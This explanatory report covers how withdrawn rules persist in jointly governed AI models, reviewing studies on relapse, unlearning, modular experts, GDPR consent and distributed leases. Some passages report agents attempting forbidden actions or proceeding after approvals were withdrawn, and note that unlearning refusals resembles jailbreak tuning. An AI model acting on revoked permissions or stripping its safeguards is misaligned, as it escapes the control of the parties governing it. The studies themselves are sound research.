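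Checking the output works nearly as well, provided the checker has the current rules. Zhu had a program check each answer and request corrections. The relapse rate was 25.0% when the program had no information about the cancellation and 2.5% when it had access to the ledger. If the hospital group leaves and an engineer updates the system prompt but forgets the output filter, the filter won't help catch relapses.

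An easier option is to leave the conversation as it is and add a note that the rule has been withdrawn, which helps, but less than deletion. In another comparison by Zhu, 13.5% of answers relapsed with no note and 14.0% with an irrelevant note of similar length. The rate was 8.7% with one sentence recording the cancellation, and 4.7% with one sentence saying what to do instead.

Listing withdrawn rules for a model can make it more likely to follow them. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws rules about format, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. It measured relapse as the share of withdrawn or replaced rules that an answer still satisfied, leaving out rules that answers often satisfy by chance. Llama-3.1-8B had a relapse rate of 13.0% on 300 test conversations. The rate rose to 38.0% when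 every user message came with the rules in force and a list of the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. Repeating the withdrawn rules seems to have prompted the model to follow them.

Listing only the rules in force gave a relapse rate of 14.8%, no better than doing nothing, although on another set of 240 conversations it lowered relapse slightly, from 11.0% to 8.4%. In Zhu's test, a similar list eliminated relapse, probably because it replaced the conversation, while the StateWise list was added to a conversation that still contained the old rule and the model's answers following it. The two studies also used different tasks, so comparing them can't establish the cause, but it suggests that a correct list of rules is not enough if the old text is still there.

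This is fairly good news for a jointly governed model whose rules sit in a system prompt. When a party leaves, the administrator can delete its rules, and every later conversation will start from the net rules alone. Relapse is then mainly a danger in conversations already under way and for agents that carry notes from one task to the next. The parties need a record of who wrote each rule to work out the net rules, but that record should stay outside the prompt. Telling the model in the prompt that the patients' association has left and that its ban on informing insurers no longer applies might have much the same effect as the "do not follow" list.

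### Recording a withdrawal and acting on it

If the old text has to stay, the model might be trained to keep track of the current rules itself. Varshney and Yadav first asked Llama-3.1-8B, without training it, to write down the current rules before each answer. Its lists were correct 0.3% of the time. The share of rules in force that it followed fell from 79% to 59%, and relapse rose from 10.9% to 16.2%.

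The researchers then trained the model in two stages. First they trained it to summarise which rules were in force and which were withdrawn, and to write answers that fitted a correct summary. Then they had it generate its own summaries and answers in new conversations, and trained it on those that passed every check, including one for relapse.

The trained model wrote a fully correct summary in 92% of turns on the kinds of rule it had practised. Its relapse rate in those same conversations was 25.8%, up from 11.0% before training. The model could correctly record that the user had withdrawn a rule and still obey that rule in the same reply. In the 300 conversations that included new kinds of rule, only 51% of summaries were correct, and the relapse rate was 24.6%.

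The cause seems to be the training in obedience. When Varshney and Yadav trained the same model only to satisfy rules in single messages, without any withdrawals, its relapse rate also rose, from 13.0% to 16.4%. Removing relapsing answers from the training data shows the model good answers but does not penalize bad ones. The rise did not occur in Qwen2.5-7B, whose relapse rate was 23.0% before the two stages and 22.0% after.

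Training on the mistake itself worked. The researchers paired two of the model's own answers to the same conversation, one that obeyed a withdrawn rule and one that passed every check, and trained the model to prefer the second. They also included some pairs in which the worse answer broke a rule still in force. After 59 training steps on 931 pairs, Llama's relapse rate fell to 9.4% on the 300 conversations and to 4.2% on the kinds of rule it had been trained on. The content of the pairs mattered. Randomly swapping the labels in half the pairs left relapse at 24.2%, and using only pairs about rules in force raised it to 28.4%.

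The benefit was smaller when the whole process was repeated with Llama, where relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, relapse fell from 23.0% to 14.4%. The training also lowered Llama's score on a general test of following instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovered most of this loss, but relapse rose to 15.2%.

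Chen and colleagues trained models for the same problem in another way. They gave one copy of a model only the requirements still in force and trained a second copy, which saw the whole conversation, to match the first copy's word-by-word predictions. This raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models. Either method could help when a rule is withdrawn mid-conversation, but neither has been tried on rules with real consequences for users.

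Developers work hard to make models obey instructions, so it would matter if this training generally made it harder for models to stop following withdrawn rules. Zhu's results for stronger models are some evidence that it doesn't, since those models have presumably had extensive training of this kind and never relapsed. But nobody has repeated the StateWise experiment on a frontier model.

### Dropping what should have stayed

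A model can avoid relapse entirely and still handle an exit badly. When the association leaves, the regulator's rule still supports the medical model's refusal to send records to employers. A model that treats the end of the association's ban as permission to send the records has applied the withdrawal too broadly.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this kind of reasoning in ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. In their simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model chose, the user withdrew the statement about priority and the model chose again. The answer should have changed in only half the cases, because in the other half the priority candidate also had the highest score.

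On average, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed and 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. The table shows some of the models, and its last column covers cases in which the model gave a brief reason before answering.

| Model | Answer should change | Answer should stay | Answer should stay, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 98.9 | 0.2 | 60.6 |
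| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Average of ten | 93.1 | 46.7 | 74.5 |

OLMo-3-7B almost always stopped choosing the candidate who had lost priority, even when that candidate had the best score. The model would have looked nearly perfect if the researchers had tested only cases where the answer should change. Anyone testing a model before an exit should therefore include many questions whose answers should stay the same.

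The models' stated reasons show how they went wrong. In one case, candidate S scored 837 and candidate X scored 774. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma-3-12B chose X on the grounds that it had the highest score. The model had apparently treated the withdrawal as disqualifying S. The equivalent mistake in the medical case would be to treat everything the association once supported as cancelled, including what the regulator also requires.

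Qwen3-32B scored much lower on harder reasoning than its earlier near-perfect score. On a set of logic problems, it answered 82.2% correctly before the withdrawal but only 40.8% afterwards when the answer should have stayed the same. The ten models averaged 30.9% in these cases and 81.3% when the answer should have changed. The second figure overstates their ability, because the correct changed answer was always "Unknown", and a model that says "Unknown" after any withdrawal will get it right.

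Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average, across the five models tested, when the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on the priority task improved by just 2.0 to 6.0 points on the others, so they may have learned the pattern of that task more than the general principle.

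Park and colleagues withdrew facts and asked for short answers, whereas a governing party withdraws rules about what a model may do. Their largest model is also far behind the best current ones. The gain from brief reasoning, from 46.7% to 74.5%, suggests that models that reason at length before answering might do better, but the study did not test this.

### Suspending only the affected actions

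An agent faces a harder version of the same problem because it may have several actions prepared when a permission ends. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) describes a simulated test of "selective withdrawal". The model receives a list of prepared actions, the conditions each depends on, and a series of events that remove or restore those conditions. At every step, it chooses one of eight options for each action, such as proceed, ask permission, withdraw or resume. A program works out the correct choice from the stated rules.

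Suppose action A needs evidence p, action B can rely on either p or other evidence q, and action C depends on neither. If a verified update invalidates p, the model should suspend A and continue with B and C. If a later event repairs p, the model should resume A unless something else still blocks it. A repair has to match the original problem, so new evidence cannot restore a revoked permission.

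Abouzahra ran three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 350 scenarios with three versions of the prompt. The models suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have. Only one of the 3,150 runs was correct throughout. None validly resumed an action, although the models had suspended so few that they rarely had the chance.

These models held on to too much, whereas most of those in Park and colleagues' study gave up too much. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies and did well on the priority task. The set-up probably matters. Park and colleagues withdrew one fact and immediately asked about the answer it supported. In Abouzahra's test, the model had to work out which of several actions an event affected and then pick from eight options in a fixed format. A developer therefore can't assume that a small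 model will always err in the same direction.

The three models never wrongly suspended any of 34 actions that had lost one support but kept another. Their low rate of suspension makes this result look better than it is, because a model that suspends almost nothing will get these cases right even if it does not distinguish them from actions that have lost all support. Qwen2.5-7B attempted forbidden actions in fewer runs than the other two (45% compared with about 93% in one set of scenarios), largely because it declined or asked for checks, and it completed less useful work.

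In a follow-up, *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained four versions of Qwen2.5-3B on examples of correct choices. One version used an original set of scenarios, and the other three used an enriched set that added alternative supports and permissions passed from one party to another. The trained models suspended between 46% and 86% of the actions they should have suspended, but the detailed results were less encouraging.

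| Test | Before training | Original set | Enriched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended despite surviving support (of 34) | 0 | 26 | 0–1 |
| Rightly suspended when a parent permission ended (of 55) | 0 | 13 | 26–41 |
| Rightly kept under an independent permission (of 18) | 14 | 12 | 6–9 |
| Rightly limited because of a banned combination (of 19) | 5 | 0 | 0–3 |

The model trained on the original set had learned to suspend actions but not to recognize when another support should keep them in force. The enriched examples seem to have fixed this, but they introduced a different problem. Suppose the hospital group lets one clinic use the medical model under the group's permission, and the regulator separately gives a second clinic its own permission. If the hospital group leaves, only the first clinic should lose access. The enriched training made the model better at cutting off users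 like the first clinic but worse at preserving access for users like the second.

The last row of the table concerns actions that are harmless alone but forbidden together. Neither training set contained such combinations, and the trained models did worse on them than the untrained one. Training a model to handle withdrawals may therefore make it worse at applying rules that the training leaves out. Abouzahra trained each version only once, and the enriched sets differed from the original in several ways, so the exact cause of each change is uncertain. The untrained model also ran at lower numerical precision than the trained ones.

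The models did better at resuming actions. In one set of scenarios, the three models with enriched training correctly resumed 31 of 34, 31 of 31 and 39 of 40 actions once a repair had arrived. These figures count only actions that the model itself had suspended, but they suggest that a small model that has handled a party's exit correctly can learn to handle the party's return.

The closest evidence on stronger agents comes from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which tested agents whose approvals were withdrawn while they were still working. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by agents running on GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models. Without a notice, the agents mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. Their main weakness in this study was failing to check whether an approval still held.

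### Who may announce a withdrawal

In the tests of relapse, it was clear who was withdrawing a rule. A model with several governing parties can't take this for granted, because a message announcing that the hospital group has left might come from the hospital group, a confused employee or somebody who wants to disrupt the service. Under the correct choices in NAQD-Env, the model should honour a stop or a revocation even if the sender's identity is poorly established, but it should never accept a new or wider permission on the same weak evidence. It should report other unverified claims, such as a claim that some evidence is out of date, but change nothing in response to them.

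A rough calculation shows the sense in this. Let p be the probability that a message is genuine, H the harm from acting without permission, and C the cost of a needless pause. Honouring a revocation is better than ignoring it when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C ÷ (H + C). If the harm is 50 times the cost of a pause, the model should honour a revocation that has more than about a 2% chance of being genuine. For a new permission the positions of H and C are reversed, because ignoring a genuine one only causes delay while accepting a fake one could cause harm. The model should then require a probability above 98%.

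The rule's obvious weakness is that anyone able to send a message can stop the model. Abouzahra acknowledges that the policy could make it easy to deny people service and did not measure the harm this would do. If people exploited the rule by forging so many revocations that fewer than 2% were genuine, honouring them all would do more harm than it prevented. Parties that can reliably prove their identity, for example with a digital signature, would have much less need to rely on weak evidence.

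Joint governance is also difficult because a party's exit can either restrict the model or free it to do more. Under the asymmetric rule, the model would act on even a doubtful message that the hospital group had left, because that exit ends permissions. But it should refuse to act on an unverified message that the patients' association has withdrawn its bans, because that amounts to a request for wider permission.

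If a party has contributed both permissions and bans, the sensible course is to suspend its permissions at once and keep its bans until somebody confirms that the withdrawal is genuine. The party would remain partly bound for a short time after choosing to leave, but a forged message could not remove a patient's protection. NAQD-Env labels every message as verified or unverified, so it does not test whether a model could tell the difference itself. A system with several governing parties would do better to have ordinary software verify messages.

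## Can a party's contribution be removed from the model's weights?

A rule learned in training is spread across the model's weights rather than stored as text that someone could delete. When a developer trains the medical model to follow the regulator's ban, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to refuse to discuss prescription changes. The same weights also help the model write grammatical sentences and explain blood tests, and training for other parties adjusts them again. The finished model contains no record of which part of a weight came from the regulator.

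Even a model divided into separate parts doesn't store each lesson in its own part. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested OLMoE, which uses eight experts at a time, by switching off the most heavily weighted ones in a single layer. In the early and middle layers, switching off seven of the eight lowered the probability the model gave to the correct next token by at most about 8% on average. In the last layer, switching off two lowered it by about 14%, and switching off seven lowered it by about 35%. The experiment measured text prediction rather than refusals, but it suggests that deleting the experts most active during a refusal would not reliably stop the refusal.

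To remove a party's rule from the weights, a developer can retrain the model without that party's examples, or adjust the trained model until the examples no longer seem to affect it. A developer who planned from the start for parties to withdraw might also have kept each party's contribution in a separate module.

### Retraining and the records it needs

Retraining gives the cleanest result, since the new model was never trained on the departed party's examples, but it is expensive. Suppose ten parties have each contributed training of equal cost. When one leaves, the developer has to repeat the training for the other nine. If the parties leave one at a time until one remains, the retraining costs 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 times as much as one party's training. For n parties, it costs n(n − 1) ÷ 2 times as much. The developer can save some of this by starting from a copy of the model saved before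 the departed party's examples were added, but still has to repeat every later stage. Retraining also produces a new model, so users face whatever changes come with replacing the old one.

The developer must also know which examples to leave out, and that information is often lost by the time training starts. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool that preserves it. Whenever the data pipeline writes a training record, the tool stores a fingerprint of the record, its source and that source's authors. If an author withdraws, the administrator changes one entry, and a query then lists every record traceable to that author. The administrator can reverse the change if the author returns. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting by whole dataset would have removed 101 times as much data as necessary, compared with 1.3 times when deleting by record. Tracking slowed data processing by 1.3% to 19%,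 depending on the software.

OriginBlame can pass on authorship that someone has already established, but it cannot discover authorship afterwards. It also treats all authors of a source equally, so one author's withdrawal marks for removal everything that author helped to write. Suppose the regulator and the patients' association together wrote the examples that teach the medical model not to send records to employers. If the association left, the tool would list those examples for removal, even though the regulator still wants the model to refuse. The developer would also need a record of which remaining parties still support the examples.

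### Forgetting without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model give the same predictions as one retrained without certain examples, using a fraction of the computation. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the developer reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to produce the answers in those examples.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, showed why methods that look only at the examples to be forgotten cannot guarantee this. The result depends on the order in which the model learned things. A model with a single weight w is enough to see the mechanism. It predicts wx for an example whose correct answer is y, and each unlearning step of size η moves the weight so as to increase the squared error:

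w_new = w + 2ηx(wx − y)

Now take two such models that learned the same material in different orders and ended with slightly different weights. Subtracting one update from the other removes y and leaves

gap_new = (1 + 2ηx²) × gap

The gap grows at every step. If 2ηx² is 0.1, the gap is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. Retraining sets a single target for both models, and two models that keep moving apart cannot both stay close to it. Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models with many weights. The proof doesn't cover language models, so they ran experiments on those.

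The experiment is especially relevant here because the researchers unlearned trained refusals. They took five models with about 1 to 14 billion weights and trained each on general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, teaching the refusals first, second, third or last, and then unlearned the refusals in the same way in every version. The table shows how far the log-probability of refusing fell under gradient ascent, so a higher number means more forgetting. The step size differed between models, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column.

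| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

In every model, unlearning was least effective when the refusals came last in training. In Qwen2.5-14B, trying to unlearn them made refusals more likely. If a party joined recently and then changed its mind, its contribution might therefore be the hardest to remove. The side effects also depended on the order. In the larger models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in an unrelated mathematics test sometimes differed by 20% or more between versions.

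The depth of forgetting also varied with training order. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two wordings of the same answer, then used unlearning to remove one of them. Under four of six training orders, only that wording became less likely, and under the other two, both did. A developer who used unlearning to remove the regulator's standard refusal might find that the medical model still refused in different words.

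These results do not rule out all unlearning. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use the material the model should keep, methods that prepare for removal during the original training, and certified procedures that rely on stronger assumptions. But using the retained material requires some of the work of retraining, and to prepare for removal, the parties must consider exit before anyone has joined.

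Unlearned material may also come back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered forgotten text after further training on harmless material that was loosely related or seemingly unrelated to it. One model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel recovered forgotten text after training on descriptions of the characters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that training on text with similar sentence structure helps to bring material back, so screening later training data by topic would not be enough. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation: unlearning suppresses the output but leaves much of the underlying structure intact, and later training can strengthen that structure again. This explanation covers only knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, not in its original training.

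Most of this evidence concerns facts and passages, and a trained rule might behave differently. If removed rules also return, a routine update could restore a departed party's rule without anyone intending it. The parties would then have to measure the disruption D again after each update, because a test on the day of the exit would soon be out of date.

### Removing a prohibition releases an ability

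If the hospital group leaves and its drug list was part of the training data, successful removal erases the list from the model. If the regulator leaves, successful removal takes out its ban on giving advice about doses and side effects. The model learned about these from general medical writing, so removing the ban leaves its knowledge unchanged but makes that knowledge available to patients.

Removing the drug list and removing the regulator's ban therefore go wrong in different ways. A model that forgets too little of the drug list may leak it, and one that forgets too much becomes ignorant about drugs. With the regulator's ban, forgetting too little leaves the model overcautious. Forgetting too much could weaken refusals that the patients' association still requires, since the training examples for both probably use similar words. Yu and colleagues measured the probability of general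 refusal phrases such as "I'm unable to assist", which any party's ban might produce. They also note that unlearning refusals is conceptually a form of jailbreak tuning, which is training that removes a model's safeguards. A developer who removed the regulator's ban this way would be using an attacker's technique and would need good evidence that it had affected only that ban.

Retraining avoids that danger but may not end the refusals. If the model learns from the association's examples to be careful with patients in general, it may still decline to discuss prescriptions, even when trained without the regulator's examples. This would not be relapse, because the new model never learned the regulator's rule, but neither patients nor the regulator would see a difference.

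### A separate module for each contributor

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo, a model that data owners can withdraw from without any retraining. It keeps each contribution separate, like the pool of small models that Feng and colleagues assembled, but joins them inside a single mixture-of-experts model.

The process starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy. In each layer, the owner adds a second network beside the public one, initially identical to it, and trains only this second network on its own data. The public network and the attention layers, which carry information from one part of a text to another, stay frozen. Every owner's added networks are trained alongside the same frozen model, which helps networks from different owners work together later even though they have never been trained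 together.

The router then has to choose between modules. Normally a developer trains it on everybody's data at once, which the owners want to avoid. Shi and colleagues instead give each module its own router embedding, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the module suits. It begins as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of the owner's documents, and the owner adjusts it while training the module. For a token that the model represents as x, module i gets the score

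score_i = r_i · x + b_i

where r_i is the router embedding and b_i is a negative correction. The correction is there because each owner compared its module only with the public network and never with the other modules. Without it, a module might claim text that another module would handle better. To assemble the model, the operators stack the embeddings as rows of one table. In the full version with eight experts, the four with the highest scores process each token, and the model blends their outputs.

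To remove an owner, the operators delete its module and its row in the table. This also removes the influence of the owner's data, because no other owner's training used it. That is a far stronger guarantee than unlearning can offer. However, Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step that tunes all the rows together on public texts chosen to resemble each owner's data. If an owner leaves after this step, the remaining rows keep a faint trace of its membership. Skipping the step lowers average performance by about one point, from 52.4 to 51.3.

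The full model has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Its seven added modules cover news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts, and the researchers played the part of the owners. Across 31 tasks, Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model and 10.1% over earlier ways of merging models. The 10.1% matches their averages of 52.4 for the full model and 47.6 for the best earlier method. The public model averaged 42.4, so the same calculation gives a gain of 24% over it, and the 41% probably comes from averaging in another way.

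| Test | Public model | Best single module | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |

Shi and colleagues tested a party's exit by removing the news module. The model got worse at writing news, and its performance on other tasks barely changed. This result is encouraging, but news was an easy case because the full model scored only 4.7 points above the public model on it, so there was little performance to lose. Mathematics would be a much harder test, because the best of the other modules scored 13.6 on it.

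In the first row of the table, no single module beat the public model on the multiple-choice tests, but the full model did. That gain comes from combining the modules, not from any one owner's contribution, so it might shrink when any of several owners leaves. When a module is removed, the router also sends that module's share of the text to the remaining modules, which may handle it differently from the public model. Removing one module would therefore restore the public model's behaviour only where the remaining modules don't affect the output.

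A module of this kind looks like a good solution for the hospital group's drug list. One drawback is the storage needed to keep a module for every party, which *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces by replacing the added modules with smaller ones. But FlexOlmo's modules all carry data and skills, not rules of conduct such as the regulator's ban.

### Modules for conduct

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, come closer, because one of their modules teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They started with a model already trained in chat and instruction-following, then added modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, in that order. These are the scores on a group of safety tests after each addition.

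| Modules in the model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.5 |
| Mathematics and code | 72.4 |
| Mathematics, code and tool use | 74.9 |
| All four, including safety | 94.0 |

More than half of the total gain came before the safety module was added. If its contributor withdrew, the score would probably fall to about 75, not to the original 51. The other modules seem to raise the score largely because the researchers mixed general chat examples into their training. Before the last stage of its training, a mathematics module scored 72.7 on safety with those examples and only 43.2 without them. A jointly governed model might likewise remain partly cautious after one party withdrew its safety module, because of a module that another party contributed for a quite different purpose.

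The modules are also less separate than FlexOlmo's. Morrison and colleagues first tried freezing all the shared layers, but a tool-use module trained that way scored only 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens could also change. They suggest that training in behaviour has to alter more of a model than training in knowledge does. So they unfroze some of the shared layers, averaged the resulting versions, and retrained the router on 5% of the examples. The averaged layers therefore contain changes from the safety module's training, and deleting the module would not remove them. To do that, the operators would have to average the layers again without the departed party's version and then retrain the router. They can redo the average only if they kept every version.

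This is a serious problem for modular exit, because FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on the freezing that failed here. It may not rule out modular exit, since the tests of freezing covered tool use and mathematics, and a module that only teaches refusals might still work with frozen layers.

Morrison and colleagues replaced some modules but did not remove any. Swapping the mathematics module for a better one raised the mathematics score by 13 points and changed every other score by at most 1.1 points. Averages can stay stable while individual answers change in opposite directions, and D would count those changes. Still, the result suggests that the effects of changing one module can stay mostly within its own subject. The modular model scored 49.1 overall, modestly below the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything.

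### When the training was lawful and the consent has ended

Under Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person may withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Anything done on the basis of the consent before it was withdrawn remains lawful. The article would rarely apply directly to governing parties, because they are mostly organisations and their rules are not personal data, but it shows how a legal system handles consent that ends after somebody has relied on it.

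If consent is withdrawn after a model has been trained, the training stays lawful. Whether the developer may keep running the model is a harder question. Nicosia, in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, explains that an organisation must stop the processing after a withdrawal unless another legal basis already applies. This rule is close to the idea of surviving support. The organisation may not ask for consent while planning to switch to another basis if the person withdraws.

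Running the model counts as processing personal data only if the model still contains some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Models do retain some of their training text. When Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 documents from its mathematics data, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on the data.

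The EDPB considers that if a model is anonymous, even unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of running it later. The same should hold when training was lawful and consent was withdrawn afterwards. If personal data remains in the model, the authorities have to decide case by case. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's commentary, notes that they might order a developer to erase data or retrain a model after unlawful training. The EDPB's opinion does not deal with withdrawn consent, so it can guide such a case only by analogy.

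The forward-looking principle also works well for rules of conduct. Answers that the medical model gave while the regulator was a member need no correction after the regulator leaves. But each new answer is a new act, so a developer could not defend a refusal next month by saying that everyone agreed to the training behind it when it took place last year.

Nicosia describes an employee who let her company use her photograph and later withdrew her consent. The company took the picture off its website within a day, but thousands of printed brochures were already in circulation. Nicosia asks whether consent is valid at all if the organisation knew from the start that it could not fully honour a withdrawal, and finds no official guidance on the point. A developer about to train a party's rules into shared weights similarly knows that it could not fully remove them later. At the least, it should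 tell the party beforehand which parts of its contribution nobody will be able to remove. A party that cares a lot about being able to leave would do better to keep its rules in a prompt or an outside filter, even if the model follows them less reliably there.

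## How fast can a withdrawal take effect, and what happens to work already under way?

A party that keeps its rules in a system prompt or an outside filter can withdraw them with a single edit, but that edit has to reach every copy of the model. A widely used model runs as many copies at once, in different cities and countries, and each copy needs the rules stored nearby to answer quickly. Suppose the parties to the medical model keep the official list of net rules in one register, and every copy works from its own stored version. When the hospital group leaves at 10:00, the register changes at once, but a copy in another city keeps using the hospital's permissions until the change reaches it. Jobs that copy started earlier may finish hours later.

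Computer scientists have worked on both problems for decades, mostly for files and access permissions. Their results carry over well because a register of rules is ordinary data. These results can establish when each copy holds the right rules, but not whether the model obeys them, and small models often fail to.

### Why a copy that loses contact cannot satisfy everyone

A system has strong consistency if all its copies behave like a single register that handles requests one at a time. In such a system, once the hospital group's withdrawal is complete, no new read from any copy can return the old rules. Eventual consistency guarantees only that the copies will agree at some point after the changes stop and the messages get through. Until then, the model may discuss a blood test with one patient and refuse to discuss the same test with another.

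In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once, a claim usually called CAP after the initials. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version in 2002, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. In their proof, consistency means strong consistency, and availability means that every request reaching a working computer eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages. They showed that in a network without clocks, no method of storing a shared value can guarantee both availability and strong consistency in every run, including runs in which messages are lost.

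In the proof, the computers are divided into two groups, G1 and G2, and the network loses every message between them. The hospital group's withdrawal arrives at G1, which must complete it because the system is available. A patient then asks a copy in G2 about a blood test, and that copy must answer for the same reason. It has received exactly the messages it would have received if the hospital group had never left, so it reads the old rules. Because the withdrawal was already complete, this breaks strong consistency.

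Gilbert and Lynch also proved that the impossibility remains when every computer has a clock, but clocks do limit the damage. Without them, a copy cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one, so a system that always answers may use old rules even when the network is working perfectly. If messages either arrive within a known time or never arrive, a copy with a clock can wait that long and then treat a missing message as a fault, so the system risks using old rules only during real faults.

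*The CAP theorem*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, warns that people usually misread the result as an invitation to pick any two of the three properties. The parties to a medical model can't choose a network that never fails, but they can choose whether a copy that loses contact with the register stops answering or carries on and risks using withdrawn rules.

They can make that choice separately for different questions. A copy that loses contact at 10:00 can keep answering questions about sleep and diet, which the hospital group's rules never covered, and decline only those about test results and doses. The theorem still counts this as a loss of availability, but patients lose much less than if the copy declined every question.

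The parties could also keep the copies consistent by treating the withdrawal as complete only once every copy had confirmed it. Patients would then keep getting answers, but one broken computer could keep the hospital group in the arrangement indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with a right to leave at any moment.

Digital signatures do not solve this problem either. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a system in which permissions and revocations are signed messages that any computer can check without a network connection. Two computers with the same messages and the same trusted starting points always get the same result. But each computer can use only the messages it holds, so a copy that never received the hospital group's revocation would still accept the old permission. Signatures are still useful because a signed withdrawal can arrive by any route, including through another copy,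 without the recipient having to trust whoever passed it on.

### The cost of asking every party every time

A very cautious design would have each copy contact every party before each answer, and answer only if all of them confirmed that their rules still stood. If each of n parties is reachable a fraction p of the time, and their failures are independent, the service is available for a fraction

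A = pⁿ

of the time. With 12 parties, each reachable 99.9% of the time, A is 0.999¹², or about 98.8%. The remaining 1.2% of a year is roughly 105 hours.

| Parties | Service available | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 9 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 26 |
| 12 | 98.8% | 105 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 427 |

If all 12 parties rented computers from the same company, their failures would overlap and the loss could be much closer to 9 hours. But if just one of the 12 were reachable only 99% of the time, the service would lose about 183 hours. Any party could also halt the whole model by unplugging its own server, which is a much greater power than the right to withdraw its rules.

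It is better for the parties to send their withdrawals to a shared register that the copies consult. A register on one computer with 99.9% availability would be down about 9 hours a year. The operators could instead spread it over five computers and act on what a majority agreed. It would then fail only if at least three were down together. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million, which is less than a second a year. Real failures are often connected, so the true figure would be worse, but the improvement is still large. A copy that couldn't reach a majority would face the same choice as before.

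### Leases put a limit on the delay

Most of these live checks are unnecessary if the copies hold leases, which are permissions that lapse at a fixed time unless someone renews them. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed them for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server sends a file with a lease of, say, 10 seconds, and will not change the file during that time without the holder's approval. The holder can keep rereading its local copy until the lease ends. When somebody wants to change the file, the server requests approval from the leaseholders, and each one discards its local copy when it approves. If a leaseholder is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

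A broken computer can therefore delay a change only until its lease ends. Each copy of the medical model would hold a lease on the rules. When the hospital group left, the register would notify all the copies, and those that replied would switch to the new rules immediately. The register would stop renewing leases on the old rules, so any copy that had missed the notice would have to stop using them soon afterwards, when its lease ended.

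Suppose each lease lasts 10 minutes and names the clock time at which it ends, and that clocks may disagree by up to 5 seconds. In the worst case, the register renewed a copy's lease just before the hospital group left at 10:00, and the copy's clock is 5 seconds slow. That copy stops using the old rules at 10:10:05. In general, a withdrawal binds every copy within

T + ε

where T is the length of the lease and ε is the largest clock error. The hospital group can be sure of this even if some copies never receive a single message about its exit.

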